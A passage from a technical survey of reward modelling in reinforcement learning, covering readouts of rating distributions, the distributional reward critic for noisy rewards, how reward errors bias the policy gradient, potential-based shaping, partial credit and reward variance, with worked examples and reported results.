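| Mean | 2.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Mode (most common rating) | 4 | +2 | +1 |
| 20% quantile | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 1.6 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

Using the mean as the reward trains the policy to maximise the average rating, so it learns to prefer the careful answer to the blunt one and the blunt one to the bland one. Using the mode trains it to satisfy the largest group and ignore everyone else. The mode is also fragile. If two people changed their rating from 4 to 0, the mode would fall from 4 to 0, while the mean would fall only from 2.4 to 1.6. Using the 20% quantile trains the policy to avoid anything that a substantial minority dislikes, even if the result is bland.

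A scalar model trained on comparisons does not reproduce the mean either. Six of the ten people prefer the blunt answer to each alternative, so the Bradley–Terry gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in both cases. The model therefore scores the blunt answer above the careful one, although the blunt answer has the lower average rating. A 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, cited by Wang, He and colleagues, explains why. When raters differ in ways the data do not record, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by how often they win comparisons, not by their average benefit.

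The right readout depends on why the ratings differ. If the four zeros are mistakes, the mode is closest to the true reward, for the same reason that majority voting works on noisy readings. If people sincerely disagree, the mean takes everyone's rating into account, provided they use the same scale. If a zero means the answer harmed somebody, a low quantile may be the best choice.

A designer also has to know whether the spread comes from disagreement among raters or from the network. The diffusion model's samples formed separate groups for 63% of the responses with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those on which the raters nearly agreed. A cautious readout would therefore often penalise responses for disagreement that did not exist. Penalising the network's own uncertainty, for instance by comparing an ensemble of reward models, is instead meant to keep the policy away from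 responses that the reward model cannot score reliably.

Cautious readouts have so far improved accuracy only slightly. When Wang, He and colleagues chose the best of 32 responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 57.8%. Using the distribution to decide when not to trust the model helped far more. When they set aside the 30% of comparisons in which the two responses' samples overlapped most, accuracy on the helpfulness part of RMB rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A designer could send these uncertain comparisons to human raters.

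## Predicting the reward as a class: the distributional reward critic

When noise is biased, a reward model that averages the readings can rank actions in the wrong order. The method by Wang and colleagues can correct the order, but it needs a good estimate of the confusion matrix and adds variance. Chen and colleagues proposed a different reward model, the *distributional reward critic* (DRC), which is a classifier. It divides the range of possible rewards into bins, learns which bin most often contains the readings for a given state, action and next state, and moves each reading into that bin.

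### Noise that shifts rewards by whole bins

An ordinary confusion matrix needs a list of reward levels, but a robot's speed can take any value. Chen and colleagues therefore define a *generalised confusion matrix* for continuous rewards. It splits the range from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$ into $n$ bins of width $\ell = (r_{\max} - r_{\min})/n$, numbered from 0. The noise then acts on a true reward $r$ in three steps:

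1. Find the true bin, $y = \lfloor (r - r_{\min})/\ell \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
2. Draw an observed bin $\tilde y$, using the probabilities in row $y$ of a confusion matrix $C$.
3. Shift the reward by the number of bins between the two: $\tilde r = r + \ell(\tilde y - y)$.

When a reward moves to another bin, it keeps its position within the bin. With a range of 0 to 3 and three bins, a true reward of 0.4 can become 1.4 or 2.4, but not 1.7.

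Real noise is rarely this simple. Chen and colleagues prove that a generalised confusion matrix can approximate any noise that keeps rewards inside their range, with an error of at most one bin width, or 0.1 for 30 bins between 0 and 3. But with 30 bins, the network has ten times as many classes to learn from the same readings.

### Recovering the true bin

The network outputs a probability for each bin. If $\hat y$ is the most likely one, the readout is

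$$\hat r = \tilde r + \ell(\hat y - \tilde y).$$

Substituting the formula for $\tilde r$ gives $\hat r = r + \ell(\hat y - y)$, so the inferred reward equals the true reward whenever the network predicts the true bin. With unlimited data, a classifier trained with plain cross-entropy learns how often each bin occurs, so it recovers the true reward if the true bin occurs most often. This condition applies to each input separately, so the noise may differ between states. The method doesn't require estimating or inverting the matrix.

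Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, with a reward range of 0 to 3 and three bins:

| | True reward | Observed rewards, with probabilities | Mean observed reward | Most common bin | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 (0.5), 1.4 (0.2), 2.4 (0.3) | 1.2 | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| Action 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 (0.6), 0.1 (0.4) | 0.7 | 1 to 2 | 1.1 |

Action 2 is better, but averaging the readings gives action 1 a reward of 1.2 and action 2 a reward of 0.7. If the policy currently takes each action half the time, action 2 has a true advantage of +0.35. Its advantage under the averaged rewards is −0.25, so the policy gradient makes the better action less likely.

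Moving each reading into the most common bin restores the order of the two actions. A reading of 2.4 for action 1 is two bins too high and becomes 0.4, while a reading of 0.1 for action 2 is one bin too low and becomes 1.1. This corrects every reading, not just the average, so no noise is left to add variance.

The readout can correct a noisy reward, but it needs an observed reward at every step because it takes the position within the bin from $\tilde r$.

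### Weighting the loss by distance

Because plain cross-entropy ignores the order of the bins, Chen and colleagues replaced it with *ordinal cross-entropy*:

$$L = \sum_t \Big(1 + \frac{|\hat y_t - \tilde y_t|}{n-1}\Big)\big(-\ln p_t(\tilde y_t)\big),$$

where $p_t(\tilde y_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the observed bin. The weight in the first bracket is 1 if the predicted and observed bins agree and 2 if they are at opposite ends of the range. With six bins, a prediction of bin 2 and an observation in bin 5 give a weight of 1.6.

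The weights matter because good rewards are rare early in training. A network can reach a fairly low cross-entropy by predicting the most common bin for every input. When the policy finds a better action, its reward lands in a higher bin, but this network still predicts the common one. The readout then lowers the good reward, and the policy gets no credit for the improvement.

Chen and colleagues trained DRC with both losses on four simulated robots. These are the average scores over 12 noise settings:

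| Loss | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 2,198.8 | 851.5 | 1,747.6 | −12.2 |
| Ordinal cross-entropy | 2,677.5 | 2,127.3 | 2,058.6 | −7.8 |

In Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which limits the number of bad examples. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, episodes always run to the step limit, so early data contain very few good rewards. With six bins and 10% noise in HalfCheetah, most early rewards fell into bin 2. The network trained with plain cross-entropy predicted that bin well and all the others poorly, while the one trained with ordinal cross-entropy soon learned bins 1 and 3 too. The size of the effect is surprising, because missing by one bin out of six raises the loss weight only from 1 to 1.2.

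As a side effect, the weights also change which probabilities minimise the loss. For action 1 in the example, the three bins occur with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. While the network correctly predicts the lowest bin, the weights are 1, 1.5 and 2, so the weighted probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The highest bin now has the largest value, so training moves the prediction towards it and away from the correct bin. Once the network predicts the highest bin, the weights reverse and training moves the prediction back, so it may keep switching between the two. To rule this out for bins at opposite ends of the range, the true bin must be more than twice as common as the other. This condition always holds if noise moves at most 30% of the readings.

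### Choosing the number of bins

The recovery formula assumes that the model and the noise use the same bins, but a designer rarely knows the noise's bins. Let $m$ be the number of bins in the model. If they don't line up with the $n$ bins of the noise, the readout shifts rewards by the wrong amount even when the classifier is perfect. Chen and colleagues call the average gap between $\hat r$ and $r$ the *reconstruction error*. For action 1, where $n = 3$, the values with unlimited data are:

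| Bins in the model, $m$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Lowest possible cross-entropy | 0 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

With $m = 2$, each bin is 1.5 wide. The readings 0.4 and 1.4 share a bin, so 1.4 is unchanged, and 2.4 moves down by 1.5 to 0.9. With $m = 6$, each bin is 0.5 wide and the noise shifts rewards by exactly two or four bins, so recovery is exact again. Too few bins generally cause larger errors than too many, and the error disappears when $m$ is a multiple of $n$. In Hopper with nine noise bins, Chen and colleagues found that DRC's score peaked when $m$ was a multiple of nine.

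With limited data, extra bins lead to overfitting, so the best choice is $m = n$. Measuring the reconstruction error requires the true reward, so the designer can use the loss to find $n$ instead. As the last row of the table shows, the loss rises until $m$ reaches $n$ and then levels off. Merging two groups of readings into one bin lowers the loss because the observed bin becomes easier to predict, but once every group has its own bin, adding more bins changes nothing. Chen and colleagues saw this in Hopper with ten noise bins, where the loss stopped rising at around $m = 10$.

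This is only a rule of thumb, because a finer set of bins can have a lower loss than a coarser one if it happens to put two common readings in the same bin.

The *general distributional reward critic* (GDRC) uses the bend to choose $m$ during training:

1. Train several DRCs with different numbers of bins on the same readings.
2. Compute how much the loss rises from each bin count to the next.
3. Give a bin count a vote if the rise after it is larger than the rise before it.
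4. Multiply the votes from earlier rounds by a discount factor, and take the inferred rewards from the network with the most votes.

In the table, the loss rises by 0.61, then by 0.42, and then not at all. No rise is larger than the one before, so no bin count would get a vote. In practice, the loss fluctuates slightly after the bend, and those fluctuations trigger the vote. The method may therefore choose somewhat more bins than the noise has, which does less harm than choosing too few.

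### A reward range that follows the policy

GDRC also has to estimate $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. It uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of the rewards observed in the last 20 rounds of training, which keeps a few extreme values from stretching the range.

Discarding the older rewards was important. In HalfCheetah with clean rewards, GDRC averaged 2,698.0 over 50 runs with the 20-round window and 1,667.9 when it kept every reward since the start. Chen and colleagues explain that the robot collects many low rewards while it is still slow. If these stay in the data, they hold down the estimated maximum after the robot has learned to run faster. Because the rewards had no noise, the reward model itself caused the entire loss of about 1,000 points.

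Moving the range also has a drawback, because each change redraws the bins and can change a transition's correct class even though its true reward is the same. DreamerV3's bins, by contrast, stay fixed throughout training.

### Results with bin-shifting noise

The main experiments used the four robots with 6, 10 or 16 noise bins. The noise moved 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the readings into other bins at random. Each of the 48 combinations had 50 runs. Chen and colleagues counted a method as best or tied if its score was within 5% of the highest.

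DRC, which was given the correct range and number of bins, was best or tied in 44 settings. The best baseline, the reward estimator by Romoff and colleagues, was best or tied in 11. GDRC, which had to estimate the range and the bins, was also best or tied in 44 settings when compared only with plain PPO and the reward estimator. In that comparison, the reward estimator was best or tied in 12 settings.

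This test favours DRC because the noise has exactly the form the method assumes. Still, DRC kept much of its performance under heavy noise. Its average over the 12 settings was 81% of plain PPO's clean-reward score in HalfCheetah and 93% in Walker2d. In Hopper it was higher than PPO's clean-reward score, probably because mild noise helps PPO explore in that task.

Noise with fewer bins was harder to remove. With 16 bins and 70% noise, 30% of the readings stay in the true bin and each of the other 15 bins gets under 5% on average. With six bins, the other five get 14% each on average, and an uneven split can push one of them above the true bin's 30%. In HalfCheetah with six bins and 70% noise, DRC scored −3.0, so the robot learned essentially nothing.

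In CartPole, every true reward is +1 and the noise changes some of them to −1. These are the scores with DQN as the underlying algorithm:

| Rewards flipped | DQN alone | Averaging | Correction with the true matrix | DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 394 | 372 | 264 | 455 |
| 20% | 313 | 436 | 382 | 455 |
| 30% | 278 | 385 | 352 | 435 |
| 40% | 252 | 285 | 228 | 332 |

DRC performed best at every noise level, but the task is easy for a classifier because the correct reward is the same for every input. Chen and colleagues also tested noise only up to 40%. At the 70% noise that Wang and colleagues tested, −1 is the most common observed reward, so a perfectly trained DRC would return −1 at every step.

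In Pendulum, where rewards run from −17 to 0, the noise used 17 bins. Adding DRC to the underlying algorithm, DDPG, did not improve scores when half or fewer of the rewards were wrong. With 90% wrong, DDPG scored −844 alone, −622 with GDRC and −321 with DRC. The true reward can still be recovered at this noise level because the true bin gets 10% of the readings, while each of the other 16 gets 5.6% on average.

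### Results with continuous noise and clean rewards

Chen and colleagues also tested GDRC with noise that does not move rewards by whole bins. One kind adds a Gaussian error. The other two replace 10% to 40% of the rewards with a random number, either between −1 and 1 or from the task's whole reward range. The scores with noise are averages over several noise levels, with 20 runs at each:

| Noise | Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
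|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 2,123 | 2,621 | 2,222 | −4.9 |
| None | Reward estimator | 2,689 | 2,736 | 2,237 | −5.5 |
| None | GDRC | 2,754 | 2,698 | 2,129 | −4.9 |
| Gaussian | PPO | 2,699 | 2,736 | 2,049 | −10.1 |
| Gaussian | Reward estimator | 2,709 | 2,872 | 2,084 | −17.0 |
| Gaussian | GDRC | 2,823 | 2,799 | 2,101 | −10.9 |
| Random, −1 to 1 | PPO | 2,744 | 2,779 | 1,955 | −7.7 |
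| Random, −1 to 1 | Reward estimator | 2,575 | 2,659 | 2,211 | −7.2 |
| Random, −1 to 1 | GDRC | 2,737 | 2,332 | 2,275 | −6.2 |
| Random, whole range | PPO | 2,649 | 2,030 | 1,929 | −31.4 |
| Random, whole range | Reward estimator | 2,572 | 2,324 | 2,235 | −43.5 |
| Random, whole range | GDRC | 2,721 | 2,388 | 2,238 | −8.4 |

On clean rewards, GDRC did about as well as the other two methods, though it came last in Walker2d. With noisy rewards, it was best or tied for best in 10 of the 12 comparisons, while the reward estimator and plain PPO were each best or tied in seven.

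GDRC lost twice, both times to plain PPO, in Reacher with Gaussian noise and in HalfCheetah with random rewards between −1 and 1. The second result may be a reporting error, because the paper's more detailed results for that case average 2,784, not the 2,332 given in the summary, and the higher figure would put GDRC level with PPO. The detailed results also disagree with the summary for the whole-range noise, so small differences in the last six rows deserve little weight.

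The clearest gain is in Reacher with random rewards from the whole range, where GDRC scored −8.4 and PPO −31.4. A classifier suits this noise because the wrong readings scatter across many bins, so the correct bin usually still has the most readings, whereas a few wildly wrong readings can move an average a long way.

The method handles Gaussian noise less well, because the readout copies the reading's position within its bin, and the noise makes that position wrong too. With bins of width 1, suppose the true reward is 0.95 and the sensor reads 1.05. The network correctly predicts the bin from 0 to 1, so the readout moves the reading down by one bin to 0.05, which increases the error from 0.1 to 0.9. Narrower bins limit this error, since it is always smaller than the bin width plus the size of the original noise.

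### When the most common bin is wrong

A biased sensor can break the recovery condition. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains simulated robots with noise that adds a nearly constant amount to every true reward of zero or below and leaves positive rewards unchanged. If the amount is about 2, a true reward of −0.4 produces readings near 1.6 and looks better than a true reward of 1. Almost no readings fall in the true reward's bin, so a DRC would learn to assign high probability to the wrong bin. The shower in Everitt and colleagues' example causes the same failure.

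Choosing the most common bin can lose the correct ranking of answers even when averaging preserves it. Suppose a checker rejects 60% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. The average observed reward is 0.4 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, so a policy trained on the averages still learns to prefer correct answers. But the most common reward is 0 for both, so a DRC doesn't distinguish them. The correction that *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* applies to its vision judge works on averages and can handle these error rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also lets the error rates depend on the prompt. A checker that is accurate overall could miss most correct answers to hard questions, and a DRC would then fail on those questions.

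Like Wang and colleagues' majority vote, the readout requires the true reward to be the same each time an input recurs. DRC would treat a slot machine's occasional payouts as noise and move them into the bottom bin.

Chen and colleagues tested DRC only with simulated noise on small control tasks, in which the agent visits similar states thousands of times. A language model's responses are nearly all different, and a dataset often contains only one rating for each, so the network would have to find each response's most common bin by generalising from other responses. No later paper appears to have extended or retested DRC.

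Recent reward models for language use ordered classes differently from DRC. *WildReward* (2026) learns from users' reactions in real conversations, sorted into four levels that rank positive engagement above the correction of an error. It uses *ordinal regression*, which *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes as placing each response on a continuous hidden scale and dividing that scale into levels at learned thresholds. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, whereas DRC's readout requires bins of equal width. *WildReward* also converts its output into a continuous score instead of choosing the most likely level.

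Viswanathan and colleagues group scores, which discards the small differences that DRC preserves within each bin. They tested this method in a simulation where the reward combined instruction following with an irrelevant bonus for style. Training on the raw reward improved style but worsened instruction following, while training on the grouped reward kept instruction following intact.

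## How errors in the inferred reward bias the policy gradient

Better evidence, noise correction and a suitable form of output all reduce the reward error but never eliminate it. The error's effect on the policy depends less on its size than on which actions it favours, so a small error can reverse the policy gradient while a large one can leave it unchanged.

### The gradient of the error

Take a one-step problem in which the policy writes a response $y$ to a fixed prompt, and let $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r(y)$ be the reward error. The policy gradient with the inferred reward splits into two parts:

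$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first part is the true gradient and the second is the bias. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) derives the same expression for a simplified language model. Each response adds to the bias its error times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the direction that makes the response more probable, weighted by how often the policy writes it. (Statisticians call this gradient the score, which is unrelated to a reward model's scores.) Because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero under the policy, the bias is its covariance with the error, so the bias is zero if the error is unrelated to the choice of response.

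Suppose a policy gives a short answer and a padded answer with probability 0.5 each. Their true rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, but the reward model overrates padding and gives the padded answer 1.1. The policy computes its probabilities by applying a softmax to one number per answer, called a *logit*. The gradient for the short answer's logit is that answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. With the true rewards this is 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.9) = 0.05, and with the inferred rewards it is 0.5 × (1.0 − 1.05) = −0.025. The bias of −0.075 is large enough to reverse the gradient's sign, so training makes the better answer less likely.

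Drawing more samples does not remove the bias from the persistent error; it only gives a more precise estimate of −0.025. More samples would help if the error in the padded answer's reward were instead noise redrawn for each sample, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. With the average reward as the baseline, the gradient estimate would then average 0.05, with a standard error of 0.011 for 100 samples and 0.001 for 10,000.

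Over several steps, each action also gets credit for the errors in the rewards that follow it. The bias is the policy gradient that the algorithm would compute if the reward error $e$ were the only reward. *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy preferences, shows that if the reward error averages at most $\delta$ in absolute size over the states and actions the policy visits, the error in the action values averages at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.02 can lead to an average error of 2 in the action values.

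This bound depends only on the size of the reward error, so it can be a poor guide to how much the error biases the gradient. In a task that never ends, an error of +0.02 at every step reaches the bound, but it raises the value of every action by 2 and so leaves the advantages unchanged. A smaller error that always favours the same action would bias the gradient more.

Using $\hat r$ only to train the critic can keep the reward model's errors from biasing the policy gradient. In generalised advantage estimation with $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline, and Schulman and colleagues proved that the gradient estimate is then unbiased however wrong the critic is. This requires computing the returns from the observed rewards, whose noise must have a mean of zero. With a lower $\lambda$, the critic's errors can bias the estimate, including those it learned from $\hat r$.

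### Errors that cancel

In a one-step problem, adding the same number to the reward of every response causes no bias, just as a baseline causes none. Without a drift penalty, multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes only the step size. Random label flips at constant rates therefore do not change the gradient's expected direction, as long as they do not reverse the order of the expected rewards.

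When an episode has several steps, an error that depends only on the state no longer cancels in the policy gradient, because earlier actions affect which states the robot reaches. If the sensor reads too high on gravel, its error adds reward for the turn that took the robot onto the gravel and for every later action that keeps it there.

The shaping terms $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which demonstrations cannot reveal, are an exception. The robot collects each state's potential $\Phi$ on arrival and pays it back on leaving, so from any state $s$ onwards the terms sum to $-\Phi(s)$, whatever it does next. Schulman and colleagues write out the consequence, where hats mark values that include the shaping terms:

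$$\hat Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad \hat V(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad \hat A(s,a) = A(s,a).$$

Potential-based reward shaping doesn't change the advantage of any action under any policy, so it doesn't change the policy gradient either. This holds even if the potential is arbitrarily wrong, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. The potential can even change during training, provided that each state has the same potential when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived.

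*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the conditions behind this result. If the task never ends, the potential must be bounded. If episodes end, the usual rule is that every terminal state has a potential of zero. Suppose a robot can finish at its destination for a true reward of 2 or at a charger for a true reward of 1, and the charger has a potential of 5 instead of zero. The shaping reward includes the 5 when the robot reaches the charger and would subtract it only when the robot left. Because the episode ends at the charger, the 5 is never subtracted, and with no discounting the charger appears to be worth 4 more than the destination.

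The potential must not depend on the action either. A potential $\Phi(s,a)$ shifts each action's value by a different amount. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must therefore add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before it chooses an action. Ordinary policy-gradient code does not do this.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that even a valid shaping term can change a real training run because of function approximation and exploration. This can happen through the critic, because training with the shaped reward and a critic $V$ gives the same temporal-difference errors as training with the true reward and a critic $V + \Phi$. Until the critic learns to subtract $\Phi$, its estimates are off by $\Phi$.

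Few of a learned reward model's errors have the form of a shaping term. Bahrpeyma restates the converse of the theorem by Ng and colleagues, that apart from a positive rescaling and a constant, shaping terms are the only changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policy for all dynamics and rewards. Bahrpeyma adds that the guarantee covers a term added to a task reward that is still present. It doesn't cover a learned reward that replaces the task reward unless somebody proves that the learned reward's error has the right form. When a language model's whole response counts as one action, a shaping term is constant for each prompt, so a bonus for long answers can't be a shaping term.

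### Harmless errors in a simplified language model

Shang and colleagues argue that some errors that do change the gradient still do little damage, and that others speed up learning. They study a policy that chooses among a finite set of responses to one prompt:

$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto e^{\phi(y)\cdot\theta},$$

where $\phi(y)$ is a fixed list of numbers describing the response, its feature vector, and the exponent is its logit. Training follows the exact gradient of the average inferred reward in infinitely small steps. They prove, as their Proposition 1, that each logit changes at the rate

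$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\phi(y)\cdot\theta = \pi(y)\hat A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z \ne y} \pi(z)\hat A(z)\,\phi(z)\cdot\phi(y),$$

where $\hat A(y)$ is the response's inferred reward minus the policy's current average. The first term is the response's effect on its own logit, and the sum is the spillover from responses with overlapping features. If the feature vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, the rate is just $\pi(y)\hat A(y)$.

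An incorrect inferred reward is usually harmless when it is below the policy's initial average reward. In this kind of policy-gradient training the average never falls, so the response's advantage stays negative and its own term in the gradient always pushes its logit down. If the average is 0.2, it hardly matters whether a dangerous answer gets −0.6 or −1, because the policy stops producing it either way. The error can do harm if the response is really the best one, or if its features overlap strongly with those of high-scoring responses.

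Errors on improbable responses matter little at first, because the factor $\pi(y)$ keeps their effect small. In Proposition 2, Shang and colleagues suppose that $\hat r$ and $r$ differ only on responses with a total initial probability of at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector. Up to time $T$, the policies trained on the two rewards then never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in the probability they give to any set of responses.

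Because of the exponential, this guarantee lasts only a short time unless the mis-scored responses are extremely unlikely at the start. With $B = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, their initial probability can be at most about 1 in 2 million for $T = 1$, and 1 in 50 billion for $T = 2$. These are short times, since the fastest logit in the next example initially moves at only about 0.4 per unit of time. So an overrated response that the policy almost never writes at the start can still take over later.

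### How a mediocre response can hold up training

Overrating a bad response above the best one is the familiar harmful error, since the policy then learns to write the bad one. The less obvious cases involve responses of middling quality. Suppose a policy can write three responses with orthogonal features of length 1. The table gives the initial rates of change when training uses the true rewards, and when the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1:

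| Response | Probability | True reward | Logit (true rewards) | Probability (true rewards) | Logit (with error) | Probability (with error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.1 | 1 | +0.072 | −0.00072 | +0.180 | +0.0252 |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.312 | +0.1397 | −0.120 | −0.0288 |
| Bad | 0.3 | −1 | −0.384 | −0.1390 | −0.060 | +0.0036 |

The average true reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.28, so the best response has an advantage of 0.72 and the mediocre one 0.52. But the mediocre response is six times as likely, so its logit rises more than four times as fast. Because probabilities must sum to one, this faster rise at first makes the best response slightly less likely, even though its own logit is rising.

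The policy can then get stuck. Once it writes the mediocre response 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the best response has an advantage of 0.216, and its logit rises at a rate of 0.002, about 33 times more slowly than at the start. With the erroneous reward, only the best response has a positive advantage, and its probability rises immediately.

True reward initially rises at a rate of 0.25 with the correct rewards, but falls at a rate of 0.0014 with the error. The true gradient is by definition the direction in which true reward rises fastest, so no reward error can produce a larger increase over a first small step of the same length. Any benefit from an error has to come later in training.

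Shang and colleagues' main theorem concerns this later gain. It compares how long it takes to come close to the best reward when training on $r$ and when training on an $\hat r$ that gives the mediocre response the lowest reward. If the best response starts with probability $p$, then as $p$ shrinks, the time grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$ with $r$ and at most as fast as $1/p$ with $\hat r$, so the difference grows without bound.

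However, the two exponents are close, so if $p$ shrinks a thousandfold, the first bound grows about 1,700-fold and the second 1,000-fold. The theorem's conditions are also strict. For true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best response must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad responses must start with a total probability between 4% and 8%.

Their simulations suggest that the effect also occurs in less extreme cases. Each simulation had five responses with the same three reward levels. The initial probability was 5%, 10% or 15% for the best response and 50% for the mediocre one. The policy stalled on the mediocre response in all three cases, and for longer when the best response started with a lower probability. When the mediocre response instead had a reward of −1, the policy went straight to the best one. Estimating the gradient from samples gave similar results.

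The same mechanism makes it harmful for the reward model to score a bad response as mediocre when the policy is more likely to produce that response than the best one. Training can then stall while the policy keeps producing the bad response, even though the best one still has the highest inferred reward.

### Responses that resemble each other

The results so far assume orthogonal features, so raising the probability of a nearly correct proof does not help raise the probability of the correct one. In a real network, the two proofs probably share many words and much of their internal representation.

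The logit equation shows how much this matters. In the three-response example, let the feature vectors of the best and mediocre responses overlap, with the bad response still orthogonal to both. These are the initial rates of change in the best response's probability:

| Overlap $\phi(\text{best})\cdot\phi(\text{mediocre})$ | With the true rewards | With the mediocre response scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
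| −0.5 | −0.0126 | +0.0360 |
| 0 | −0.0007 | +0.0252 |
| 0.5 | +0.0112 | +0.0144 |
| 0.9 | +0.0207 | +0.0058 |

With a strong positive overlap, learning the mediocre response helps the policy learn the best one, so the supposedly beneficial error of giving the mediocre response the lowest score slows learning. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can be permanently harmful. Under conditions on the length and overlap of the feature vectors, a policy trained with the error never makes the best response more likely than the mediocre one, while training on the true reward succeeds. They also prove that with a negative overlap, it is training on the true reward that can fail, because the policy may never progress beyond the mediocre response.

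Nobody has a reliable way to measure this overlap for every pair of responses a language model might write. The theory also covers only a single prompt with fixed features and exact gradients, all of which Shang and colleagues list as simplifications.

### Partial credit for half-right answers

Designers often deliberately give partial credit, for example to a program that passes half of its tests. If only a fully correct answer is worth anything, partial credit is a reward error that gives a middling reward to answers with a low true reward.

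Shang and colleagues tested this on instruction following. They took 4,000 prompts and added the same two instructions to each, such as starting the response with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using GRPO with 96 responses per prompt. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, while the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

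When the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern with two other small models, although they chose which instruction pairs to report as representative.

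The all-or-nothing reward was also unreliable. In the main setting where it beat partial credit, the policy learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. If the policy follows both instructions once in 1,000 attempts, about 91% of groups of 96 attempts contain no success and give GRPO no gradient, so the outcome depends heavily on a few lucky samples early in training.

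Some other pairs were counterexamples. The policy learned both instructions quickly under partial credit despite a large initial gap between them, and for one such pair the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues also cite work by Sun and colleagues on tasks where fully correct answers are almost absent at the start. On those tasks, starting with partial credit and later switching to the all-or-nothing reward worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. A designer can estimate how often the initial policy gets each part right before choosing a reward, but that estimate does not reliably show which reward will work better.

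### Accurate rewards that barely differ

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly. Suppose it gives the three responses in the example 1.00, 0.98 and 0.80. These scores equal 0.9 plus a tenth of the true rewards, so they preserve the ranking and the direction of the gradient. But the gradient is a tenth as large, so training takes ten times as long at the same learning rate.

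*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the inferred reward over the responses that the current policy writes to a prompt. It is 0.71 for the true rewards in the example and 0.007 for the compressed scores. The gradient is a covariance between the reward and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so it shrinks towards zero as the reward's standard deviation does. The paper also proves that the higher derivatives shrink, which prevents the gradient from recovering quickly. The time needed for either the inferred or the true reward to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

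For a single prompt, a higher learning rate would make up for reward differences that are too small. The problem is harder to fix when a reward model separates the responses to some prompts well and to others hardly at all, or when most of its output range goes to responses that the policy never writes. GRPO's standardisation enlarges small reward differences, along with the errors in them.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. ArmoRM played the part of the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy's own responses and not from the UltraFeedback dataset. They built a sixth by compressing the differences between the true rewards while keeping the ranking. All the rewards were on the same overall scale:

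| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Ranking accuracy on the policy's responses | Ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

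They then trained the policy with RLOO for six passes over the prompts. The compressed reward was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For roughly the first two passes, training on one learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

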